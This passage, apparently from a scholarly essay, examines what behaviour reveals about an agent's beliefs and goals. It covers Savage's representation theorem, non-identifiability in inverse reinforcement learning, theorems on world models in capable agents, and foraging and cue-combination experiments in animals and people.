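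Bennett doesn't need any facts about evolution for this. He points out that people were attributing thoughts and desires long before anyone had a theory of evolution. He keeps the principle that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, which he regards as true by definition. This is a much weaker assumption than Dennett's, since an animal could satisfy it while having foolish desires and mostly false beliefs. We would then have to find out whether a creature also reasons well. However, Bennett assumes that in most cases the animal is in a situation where it can get food. The mouse that runs from every rustle is usually not in a situation where running will save it, so it's unclear whether his rule would let us say that it believes there is a predator.

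Dennett replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept may be an inflated description of a list of reflexes to another. This is a fair worry, but experiments seem able to address it. If the concept *food* unifies an animal's behaviour and isn't just shorthand for a list of reflexes, the animal should respond suitably to signs of food that the listed reflexes don't cover.

Bennett meant his test for whole animals, but we can try a similar one on the CGRP neurons. The things that make them fire have no single physical stimulus in common. *Danger* describes most of them fairly well, but *stop what you are doing* fits at least as well, since it also covers a full stomach. Bennett thought that his rule would often leave the content of an animal's thoughts indeterminate, and it seems to do the same for these cells.

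## Formal results on what behaviour reveals about inner states

Bennett thought that an animal's behaviour would often leave the content of its thoughts open. Decision theorists and computer scientists have worked out how much behaviour leaves open under precise assumptions. Some theorems show that creatures with very different beliefs and goals can behave identically, while others show that no system could succeed at enough different tasks without information about its surroundings.

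### What Savage proved

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, we can describe the person as maximising expected utility. Gaifman and Liu describe his system in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. It has a set of states of the world, such as a wet winter and a dry one, and a set of consequences, such as having three nuts to eat. An act is a function $f$ that pairs each state with a consequence, and the person ranks all the acts.

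Savage's conditions apply to this ranking. For example, someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$ also has to prefer $f$ to $h$. If two acts have the same consequences in a dry winter, only their consequences in a wet winter can affect which one the person prefers. If the ranking meets all the conditions, there is a probability $p$ for each state and a utility $u$ for each consequence such that the person always prefers the act with the higher

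$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Some of Savage's assumptions are hard to accept. The person has to rank acts that have the same consequence in every state, which could include an act that leads to enjoying a picnic in the sun even if it rains. Gaifman and Liu consider some of what Savage needed for his proofs problematic and look for a simpler system.

Even if a person met every condition, it wouldn't follow that anything in her head stored a probability or multiplied it by a utility. A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape that minimises its area without measuring any areas. An animal with only a long list of inherited habits could satisfy Savage's conditions if the habits happened to fit together. The theorem also applies equally to Ruth and Sally, the robots that ran different programs but behaved alike.

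Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that people maximise expected utility. Suppose a woman's choices fit a probability of 1/2 for rain and 1/2 for no rain. We could say instead that her degree of belief in each is 1/4, and that she weights utilities by the square roots of her degrees of belief. Since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, she would make the same choices, but her degrees of belief would add up to only 1/2.

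Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds nothing in these theorems to show that the probabilities we construct from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that the theorems can tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. One reply, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, is that the best explanation of why someone's preferences fit expected utility is that she really has those beliefs and desires. This reply is reasonable when we have no other evidence and the rival description is as contrived as the one with square roots. It is less convincing for an evolved animal, because selection might have given it a set of simple rules that produce good choices without using anything like a probability.

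### Two squirrels

A red squirrel and a grey squirrel are burying nuts for the winter. Nuts on low ground rot if the winter is wet, and jays find nuts on high ground if it is dry. The red squirrel thinks a wet winter and a dry one are equally likely and values a nut at 1 in either. The grey squirrel thinks the chance of a wet winter is 1/4, but it values a nut at 2 in a wet winter and at 2/3 in a dry one.

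| Probability × value of a nut | Wet winter | Dry winter |
|---|---|---|
| Red squirrel | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 |
| Grey squirrel | 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |

If a squirrel buries five nuts on high ground and two on low ground, it will have five to eat in a wet winter and two in a dry one. Both squirrels value this plan at 3.5. They value every other plan equally too, because only the products affect their choices. In general, if probabilities $p_i$ and values $w_i$ fit a creature's choices, then so do any other probabilities $q_i$ that are above zero, provided we change the values to

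$$w_i' = \frac{p_i w_i}{q_i}$$

Giving both squirrels the same evidence doesn't help us tell them apart. Suppose both see a red sky, which they know is twice as common before wet winters as before dry ones. The red squirrel then puts the chance of a wet winter at 2/3, and the grey squirrel puts it at 2/5. For the red squirrel, the products are 2/3 and 1/3. For the grey squirrel, they are 2/5 × 2 = 4/5 and 3/5 × 2/3 = 2/5. In both cases, a nut on high ground is now worth twice as much as a nut on low ground, so the squirrels respond to the sky in the same way even though they still disagree about the weather.

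Savage gets a unique probability because he assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. This rules out the grey squirrel's values, since a nut is worth more to it in a wet winter than in a dry one. Under Savage's assumption, only probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 fit what the squirrels do. But no choice between ways of burying nuts could show that the assumption is true, because the grey squirrel, for which it is false, chooses as it would if it were true. A nut may well be worth more in a winter when other food is scarce.

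The test in the last section, which offered two mice a seed for correctly guessing whether a predator had made a rustle, depends on the same assumption. If the mouse that exaggerated the odds of a predator also cared only a tenth as much about seeds when a predator was nearby, it would guess the same way as the other mouse.

Perhaps some of these differences are only in how we describe a creature. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers an account of when two descriptions of someone's beliefs and utilities amount to the same thing, and finds that descriptions can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The descriptions of the woman with the square roots may differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature do. The squirrels' case seems different, because one expects a dry winter and the other doesn't, so at most one has the probabilities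 right.

### Inferring rewards from a policy

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher observes a policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it by looking for rewards that would make that policy optimal. She usually knows how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a difficulty with this approach in 2000. If every outcome has the same reward, whether zero or seven, then every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

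Ng and Russell avoided the silly answers by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But their rule chooses between reward functions that all fit the policy, and a mouse's real goals might not give its policy a wide margin.

There are also more interesting reward functions that fit. Let $\gamma$ be a number below one by which we discount each later step, and let $\Phi$ be any function that gives a bounded number to each situation. If we replace the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

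$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

then the best policy stays the same. When we add up the extra terms over time, what we add on arriving in a situation cancels with what we subtract on leaving it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the starting situation remains, and the mouse can't do anything about where it starts.

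Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for entering its burrow and 0 for anything else. It can be far from the burrow, near it or inside it, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $\Phi$ be 5 near the burrow and 0 elsewhere. Under the new reward function, the mouse gets 4.5 for coming near and then −4 for going in. It seems to love approaching its burrow and hate entering it. But if it stays near the burrow, it gets −0.5 at every step, a discounted total of −5, so it still does better to go in. A mouse that starts far away gets a discounted total of 0.9 for going home under either reward function. We would describe the two mice's feelings about the burrow very differently, even though they take the same path to it.

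More recent work uses agents that choose partly at random. In the *maximum-entropy* model, an agent chooses an action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's long-run value, so it usually does what is best for it but sometimes does something else. The probabilities contain more information than a list of best actions. Even so, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that produce a given policy $\pi$. Leaving out the dependence on time, it is

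$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

where $\nu$ can be any function of the situation. Each choice of $\nu$ gives a different reward function and the same behaviour.

The simplest choice is to set $\nu$ to zero everywhere. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy is then a reward function that explains the policy. If a mouse turns left three times out of four, we can assign rewards of −0.29 to turning left and −1.39 to turning right, which makes a left turn three times as likely as a right turn. These rewards are calculated from the mouse's choices, so they explain the choices only by assuming that the mouse prefers the turn it makes more often.

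According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. If the agent doesn't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has the inferred reward function.

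Researchers have also looked for conditions under which behaviour reveals more about an agent's rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves exactly which changes to the rewards leave the agent's likely paths the same. These are the changes that, in the situations the agent reaches, don't by themselves make any action it takes better or worse than its average action there.

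*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the situation, not on the action. Behaviour then determines these rewards up to a constant if the environment meets a certain condition. For example, if a mouse can stay in its chamber or move to another, its preference between staying and moving reveals the difference in reward between the chambers. But if a conveyor belt takes it to the next chamber whatever it does, its actions reveal nothing about which chamber it likes. Even when the mouse can choose its chamber, we have to assume that it doesn't mind the effort of moving. Like Savage's assumption about the value of a nut, this assumption can't come from the choices we are interpreting.

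*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the problem to games in which a follower responds to a leader. If the follower has three actions, a single pair of policies gives only two independent equations, too few to recover three unknown weights in the follower's reward function. The goal is therefore to find a reward function that leads to approximately the same responses. That may be enough for an engineer, but not for someone who wants to know what the follower's inner states are about.

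### Goals and ways of deciding

So far, the researcher has assumed that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They described an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and has to find a pair for which

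$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always some planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy. Suppose a mouse always runs from cats. The natural explanation is that it wants to stay alive and is good at it. But it may also want to be eaten and be bad at achieving that, or have no goals at all and run anyway, or get a reward at each moment for doing whatever it does at that moment. All of these descriptions fit its behaviour perfectly.

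Choosing the simplest explanation, as we do with everyday puzzles, does not reliably solve this one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the mouse's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions then produce a planner that always outputs that policy and a reward of zero. If the shortest program for any fitting pair has 10,000 bits, the program for this foolish pair will be only slightly longer, provided the computer language is a reasonable one.

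Nor does simplicity help us decide whether the mouse wants to live or die. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with a reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The pair with everything reversed fits as well as the original, and it costs two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair for a human being is much more complicated than the foolish ones. One of their examples is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes the offers, but a sensible description also has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake and why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which the sensible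 pair was a single digit.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether evolution could supply what is missing. Choices that look irrational may have been the best our ancestors could make in their surroundings with limited time to think. They objected that this would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes our goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which they are certain is false. The second objection seems right about people who use contraception. The goals of a mouse running from a cat match fairly well, but then we are using a guess about the mouse's goals to interpret its behaviour, rather than inferring its goals from its behaviour.

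Bennett's principle that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants would rule out the mouse that wants to be eaten. This seems reasonable, since it is hard to see what wanting to be eaten would mean for a mouse that spends its life avoiding it. The principle does not rule out a mouse that just wants to do whatever it is doing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

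We might do better by looking inside the mouse. If we found a brain state that seemed to score outcomes, and changing the score changed what the mouse did, we would have evidence against the description in which the mouse has no goals. We still could not rule out the reversed description, which treats every high score as a low one and predicts the same effects. But we would know that something in the brain functioned as a score, which we could not learn from the policy.

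### The good regulator

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes how we can sometimes use two of a goal, a model and a policy to find the third. Planning goes from a goal and a model of how the world works to a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning goes from a policy and a model to a goal. The paper's theorem goes from a policy and a goal to a model. Similarly, if we knew how much a squirrel valued a nut in each kind of winter, we could calculate from its behaviour how likely it thought each winter was.

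The cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had earlier tried to show that successful behaviour requires a model, in their 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps outcomes steady, as a thermostat does. They measured steadiness by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in different ways. If its responses lead to different outcomes, there is always one response that it could stick to without making the outcomes any less predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, varying them achieves nothing. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same situation in the same way. Its behaviour is then a mapping from situations to actions, which is why Conant and Ashby regarded it as a model of the system.

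Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Richens and colleagues emphasise a more serious problem, which is that the mapping can give the same action for every situation. For example, a brick that holds a door shut does the same thing whatever happens on the other side, but few people would say it models the door.

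Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that covers all good regulators and uses a different notion of a model. An observer decides which conditions count as good, then finds a set of combinations of the regulator's and environment's states from which conditions always stay good. Each state of the regulator can then count as a "belief" that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set.

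A thermostat is meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It turns the heater on at 19 and off at 25. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. If the thermostat is started properly, the room is always between 19 and 24 degrees when the heater is on, and between 20 and 25 when it is off. We can therefore say that whenever the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" the temperature is between 19 and 24. Its "beliefs" change as the temperature does, and they stay true.

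This is a weak notion of belief. The thermostat's beliefs can't be false while it works as the theorem assumes, and even the brick has a belief, that the door is in one of its possible positions. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model can be trivial. They also regard it as something the observer attributes to the regulator, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, although the patterns that make the attribution possible are real. They suggest that when the regulator is an organism, the biologist's choice of which conditions count as good may stand in for a hypothesis about its evolutionary history. Selection would then help determine what counts as success, but different observers could still attribute different beliefs to the same animal.

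### Agents that cope with change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, made much stronger assumptions and got a more substantial model. Their agent makes a decision that doesn't affect its surroundings, and the observer knows how the agent's utility depends on the decision and the surroundings. The agent makes the best or nearly the best decision after any of a large set of changes to the surroundings, including random mixtures of changes. For almost all such tasks in which the best decision depends on the surroundings, the observer can work out from the agent's decisions which variables cause which others, and how strongly. This applies only to variables that influence the agent's utility.

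Suppose a mouse can feed in the open or stay in its burrow. Feeding is worth 1 if there is no hawk and −4 if there is one, and staying is worth 0. We want to find $h$, the chance that a hawk comes when we dim the lights. We set up trials in which we dim the lights with probability $q$ and otherwise lock the hawk out, and the mouse knows $q$ but not which of these we have done. Feeding is then worth

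$$q(1-5h) + (1-q) = 1 - 5qh$$

so the mouse should stop feeding when $q$ reaches $1/(5h)$. If it stops when $q$ is 1/2, then $h$ is 2/5. We can repeat the trials with bright lights, and if we get a different value for $h$, then the lights affect the hawk.

The proof uses the same idea. The observer changes the mixture until the agent's best decision changes, then solves an equation. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best available, the observer still gets an approximately correct causal model, and for small shortfalls its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. "Almost all" excludes some specially arranged cases, such as one where a variable affects how widely the agent's utility varies but not its average, so the agent's decisions reveal nothing about that variable. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to work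 out good decisions.

No mouse comes close to meeting these assumptions, because it would have to respond well to a vast range of changes, many of which it has never met. In this example, we also had to tell the mouse the odds. The theorem is best understood as an account of what perfect adaptability would require.

### Agents with many goals

The later theorem by Richens and colleagues allows the agent's actions to change its surroundings. The agent lives in a world with a finite number of situations, all of which it can reach from one another. It can see which situation it is in, and the chances of getting from one situation to another never change. We can give it any of a large set of goals, each of which consists of one or more sequences of steps. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The observer can then estimate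 the probability $P$ that an action leads from one situation to another with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A lever that has a 30% chance of opening a door on each pull illustrates the proof. We ask the agent to pull it ten times, but first to choose left or right. If it goes left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times, and if it goes right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 2, going left has a 38% chance of success, so the best agent goes right. When $r$ is 3, going left has a 65% chance, so it goes left. We can infer from this switch, without seeing the lever work, that the door opens between roughly 26% and 35% of the time. Longer goals narrow the range. For an agent whose chance of success is within a tenth of the best possible, the theorem limits the error for this lever to about 0.07 if $n$ is 101, and to about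 0.007 if $n$ is 10,001.

The theorem applies only to agents whose goals take more than one step. An agent that cares only whether the door opens right now has to know which of two levers is more likely to open it, but it would choose the same lever whether the chances were 90% and 10% or 30% and 20%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can extract even a rough model of the probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the immediate results of its actions.

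They also tried a version of their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the extracted model was still low if the agent did well on average. The error also shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem. This suggests that the result is more robust than its assumptions imply, at least in a very small world.

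*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since weakened the assumptions to allow for agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. For random agents, it requires $\delta$ to be below 1/2. A limit of this kind is needed because an agent that chose between left and right by tossing a coin would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible success rate, yet we could learn nothing about the lever from its choices.

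Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked what we can learn from an agent with only one reward function. If there are $n$ situations and $m$ actions, there are $m^n$ policies that give a fixed action for each situation. Before we know anything about the environment, each of these is equally likely to be the best one, because we could swap the labels on the actions. Learning which policy is best therefore gives us exactly

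$$\log_2 m^n = n\log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. For ten situations and four actions this is 20 bits, which is very little, since it takes 360 numbers to describe all the chances in such an environment.

Calling these bits the agent's model is also odd. One of the policies is to do the same thing in every situation. If that policy is the best one, learning this also gives us 20 bits about the environment, even though an agent that follows it doesn't need to sense anything. The information is available to someone who knows that the policy is the best one. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form a model inside the agent would take.

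### Looking for the model inside the agent

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the most direct result about inner states. Suppose a mouse has seen a cat go behind either the left-hand wall or the right-hand wall, and the walls now look the same. The mouse must bet on whether the cat will come out on the left, and the chance is 90% if the cat went left and 10% if it went right. If the mouse's memory is in the same state in both cases, it will make the same bet in both, and one of the bets will be bad. The bad bet succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, a loss of 8/9 of the best possible chance of success. If both cases are equally common, the average loss is 4/9. A mouse with a lower average loss must have different memory states in the two cases.

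This is close to premise 3a, which requires a process to have states that vary with something important to the organism and affect its behaviour suitably. Nayebi derives both parts from the mouse's success, without looking at its brain. But the memory in his theorem is whatever the mouse's past affects and its bets depend on. It could be a few cells, a pattern across the whole brain or the way the mouse is standing. He also shows that if two agents succeed at the same tasks and don't distinguish more cases than they have to, their memory states must match up after we relabel them. We can therefore learn which cases the states distinguish, but not which state goes with which case.

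Successful betting also doesn't reveal how likely the mouse thinks each outcome is. It will bet on the left whether it thinks the left has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi proved that even perfect betting on every such question doesn't generally reveal the probabilities. The observer can recover them by letting the mouse choose between betting on the cat and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. This works because the bet and the lottery have the same prize, which is the kind of assumption that made Savage's probabilities unique.

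None of these theorems locates a model in a brain or a network. Richens and colleagues make clear that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. An agent could satisfy the theorem's conditions by looking up its actions in a huge table that lists the best action for every goal and every possible history. We can work out that the lever opens the door about three times in ten by comparing the entries for $r=2$ and $r=3$, but no entry contains the number 0.3, and changing one entry wouldn't change what the agent does about the lever in any other case.

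Richens and colleagues argue that a capable network's activity must encode a world model, because its policy depends on that activity. This seems right of its activity across all the goals we might give it. But while the network pursues one goal, its activity only has to determine the next action. The world model we extract by testing it on thousands of goals may never be present in the network all at once.

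The extracted model also can't explain mistakes very well, and a state with content must be able to be wrong. In the main theorem, the agent is competent, so the extracted model is close to the truth. Richens and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent does well by the standards of its own model, which may be false, and the same method recovers that model. But this variation assumes that the agent has a model.

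Researchers use probes and causal interventions to look for a model inside a network. Richens and colleagues worry that the interventions may be circular as evidence, because an agent that adapts properly to them must already have a causal model. This would be a problem if researchers assumed that the agent would adapt, but they change the network's state and observe what it does, and its behaviour may well stay the same. Such experiments, rather than theorems about capable agents, have revealed what look like plans inside some trained networks.

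## Behavioural tests of optimality in animals and people

Most theorems about world models apply only to agents that are optimal or nearly so. Biologists have tested how close real animals come to this mostly by watching them forage, because a foraging animal makes the same kind of choice repeatedly and its gain from each choice can be measured.

### A bird with two kinds of prey

Suppose a bird hunts two kinds of insect. Prey A gives it 10 units of energy and takes 2 seconds to handle, and prey B gives it 6 units and takes 3 seconds. The bird can't search while handling prey, so if it stops for a B, it loses 3 seconds in which it might have found an A.

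If the bird meets A at a rate of $r$ per second of searching and eats nothing else, each second of searching brings in $10r$ units and leads to $2r$ seconds of handling. Its overall intake per second is

$$\frac{10r}{1+2r}$$

Each B gives the bird 2 units per second of handling, so it is worth stopping for only if the bird would otherwise get less than that. Eating only A gives the bird more than 2 units per second when $r$ is above 1/3, so it should ignore B once it meets an A more than once in every three seconds of searching.

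The abundance of B doesn't affect whether the bird should eat it. If the bird meets one A and one B every two seconds, it gets 2.5 units per second by eating only A and about 2.3 by eating both, and more Bs would lower the second rate further. The model also predicts a sudden switch, with the bird eating every B when $r$ is just below 1/3 and none when it is just above.

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, tested these predictions on five captive birds. A moving belt carried two kinds of prey past each bird, both made from mealworms, one more profitable than the other. When both kinds were rare, the birds took either. When the profitable kind came along more often, the birds ignored the poorer kind, however common it was. This matched the less obvious of the two predictions. But the birds didn't switch to the profitable kind alone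 in a single step. Krebs and colleagues suggested that they were spending some time sampling the prey to learn what was available.

Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, presented prey in random order because birds in some earlier experiments might have been able to predict which item would come next. The great tits ate the better prey in 95% of cases. When the better prey was scarce enough that they should have eaten everything, their treatment of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking it in 77% of cases. When the better prey was common, their treatment of the poorer prey differed from always attacking it in 67% of cases, but no bird ever gave up the poorer prey completely.

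Other animals behave similarly. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that experiments have consistently counted against the all-or-nothing prediction, although a critic's tally found that over 75% of relevant studies supported a preference for the most profitable prey. He and John Krebs had found only 11 clear quantitative fits among 125 studies of foraging models, though about 64% of the studies were not designed to test for one. He concluded only that animals tend to choose what gives them more food in less time.

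A model can fit behaviour well even when its assumptions are false. In 1977, John Goss-Custard reported that redshanks on 16 British mudflats chose worms of the sizes that would maximise their intake. Goss-Custard, Whitt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Foraging by Common Redshanks Tringa totanus on the Polychaete Worms* and found that some of the model's major assumptions were false. The original study treated ragworms and catworms as a single food supply, but in the new analysis the birds' intake fell as catworms became more common. Catworms eat ragworms, and Goss-Custard and colleagues suggest that the ragworms may escape by burrowing beyond the reach of a redshank's four-centimetre bill. If so, the model counted catworms as food when their presence was putting ragworms out of reach. The model's success did not justify concluding that redshanks have a state that represents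 the abundance of worms of both species.

### Rules that do nearly as well

*Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging* (Křivan, 2010) lists several explanations biologists have given for why birds keep taking some of the poorer prey, including mistakes in telling prey apart, poor estimates of how often prey comes along, and limited memory. In *A mechanistic model for partial preferences* (2000), predators know exactly how much prey there is, but only within the range of their senses, and this limit is enough to make the sudden switch gradual. Křivan adds competition, an explanation that doesn't require ignorance. Competing predators that eat only the better prey make it scarcer, and the stable outcome can be for each of them to take some of the poorer prey. But a bird alone at a conveyor belt can't make prey scarcer, so competition could explain the great tits' behaviour only if they brought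 the habit from the woods.

These explanations attribute different errors to the bird. A bird that estimates abundance accurately but misidentifies some of the prey could eat the same proportion of Bs as one that identifies all the prey correctly but misjudges abundance.

A bird might even manage without any estimate of abundance, using a simple timer that restarts whenever it eats an A. The bird takes a B only if it has searched for two seconds since its last A. If As turn up at random, the chance that none has turned up in the last two seconds of searching is $e^{-2r}$, so the bird eats that proportion of the Bs it meets. The table compares this bird with a perfect forager when there is a B for every two seconds of searching.

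| As met per second of searching | Best response to B | Share of Bs the timer bird eats | Timer bird's intake, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | eat all | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | ignore | 37% | 96% |
| 1 | ignore | 14% | 97% |

The timer bird always gets at least 95% of the best possible intake in these conditions, and it shows the same gradual change as real birds. Nothing in it calculates a rate or compares the profitability of different prey. Selection may have set the timer to two seconds because of those quantities, but that doesn't mean the bird represents them.

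We could still say that the timer represents how scarce A is, since it tends to run longer when As are scarce and its effects suit that circumstance, which is all that premise 3a requires. Or we could say that it represents the time since the last A. If two seconds pass without an A while As are plentiful, the timer is mistaken under the first description but not the second. We can't determine which description to prefer from the bird's intake.

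Behaviour can rule out this particular timer, though. Getty and Krebs, in *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, changed the mix of hidden prey unpredictably and found that great tits adjusted their attacks in the right direction, but late. The birds' choices best suited average conditions over several hours, reaching back into the previous day. Great tits must therefore keep some trace of what they met hours ago, which a two-second timer can't do. The trace could be a running average, or perhaps a habit that each meal strengthens or weakens a little.

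Stephens describes an experiment that shows a little more of the rule an animal is following. Alan Kamil and his colleagues gave blue jays a choice between two food sources. One provided prey quickly but stopped for good after three, six or nine items, depending on the treatment. The other was mediocre but never ran out. The best policy was to count the items from the first source and leave after the last one. The jays seemed to combine counting with a rule of leaving after a run without prey. A jay that does this wastes some time when the number of items is fixed, but if the number suddenly goes up, it is less likely to leave too early than a bird that only counts.

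The researchers learned this from *when* the jays left, including when they left at the wrong time. They would have learned much less from total intake. Stephens makes a related point about a well-known model of when to leave a patch of food. In that model, the best time to leave is when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average for the whole habitat. A bird can satisfy this mathematical condition without measuring either rate.

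There is also some doubt about what the animals are maximising. Stephens describes experiments by Thomas Caraco and colleagues on yellow-eyed juncos, small American songbirds. Juncos getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred a fixed reward to a variable one with the same average, while those getting too little preferred the variable one. A bird that cared only about its average intake would have no reason to prefer either. But suppose a junco needs 15 seeds to survive the night and can have either ten for certain or an even chance of none or twenty. It can survive only by taking the gamble. The juncos may have been minimising the risk of falling short, in which case a state that guides their choices might be about that risk and not about seeds per minute. Early results on another bird, the bananaquit, did not show the same pattern.

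### Combining sight and touch

Someone who picks up a book can judge its thickness by sight and by touch. Each judgement contains some error, so the two usually differ slightly. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, compared the way people combine the two judgements against the best way to combine them.

Let $\hat S_V$ be the estimate from vision and $\hat S_H$ the estimate from touch. Their variances, $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$, measure how widely each estimate scatters from one occasion to the next. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and no height is more likely than any other beforehand, the best combined estimate is

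$$\hat S = w_V \hat S_V + w_H \hat S_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}$$

with $w_H = 1 - w_V$. The more reliable sense gets more weight, and the result scatters less than either estimate on its own:

$$\sigma_{VH}^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

Ernst and Banks had four people judge the height of a horizontal bar about 55 millimetres tall. The participants saw the bar as a pattern of dots with apparent depth and felt it between finger and thumb through two devices that pushed back like a solid object. To make vision less reliable, Ernst and Banks scattered the dots in depth. They first measured the smallest height difference each person could detect with one sense at a time. This threshold was about 8.5% of the height by touch. By sight, it rose from 4% with no scatter to 20% with the most scatter.

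These measurements fixed the predictions in advance: the weight on vision should fall from about 0.82 to about 0.15 as vision worsens. Ernst and Banks then showed people bars that looked up to six millimetres taller or shorter than they felt, and asked them to compare these with ordinary bars. If a bar looks 58 millimetres tall and feels 52, the formula gives about 57 when vision is clear and about 53 when it is at its worst. As vision worsened, people's judgements shifted from sight towards touch much as predicted, and having both senses improved their precision by about the predicted amount. None of them had noticed any difference between what they saw and what they felt.

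This is impressive evidence about the whole person, at least when sight and touch conflict only slightly. The seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might start to ignore one sense if the difference were much larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) also point out that what people saw and felt in this work came from the same place.

It is tempting to conclude that the brain contains an estimate of how reliable each sense is. The scatter of the dots changed at random from trial to trial, so the brain had to set the weights within the one second that each bar was there. But Ernst and Banks explained how it could do so without calculating a variance or a weight. Suppose each of a set of visual neurons responds most to a particular height, and less to heights on either side. A clear sight of the bar produces a narrow peak of activity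 across the set, and a blurred one produces a broad peak. A similar set of neurons responds to touch. If the brain multiplies the two patterns together, height by height, the result is

$$e^{-(x-58)^2/2\sigma_V^2} \times e^{-(x-52)^2/2\sigma_H^2}$$

and this has its peak at exactly the weighted average in the formula. The narrower pattern pulls the peak towards itself.

In one sense, the width of the pattern then represents reliability, since it varies with reliability and affects the judgement in a suitable way. But it is not a separate signal that another part of the brain could use to decide, say, whether to turn on a light. A third possibility is that people have learned to trust their hands whenever things look speckled. Such a person would pass the test with scattered dots but might fail it with fog. Results like those of Ernst and Banks show what a mechanism has to achieve, but they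 are consistent with all three candidates.

### Choices that fall short

People do not always combine information so well. In a 2018 review, *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected eight kinds of finding in which people's perceptual decisions were worse than they could have been. People gave the wrong weights to different cues, balanced speed and accuracy poorly, and were too confident or not confident enough. They also often adjusted too little to how common something was. For example, someone looking for a faint flash should say "yes" more readily when flashes are common, but people often don't make a large enough change.

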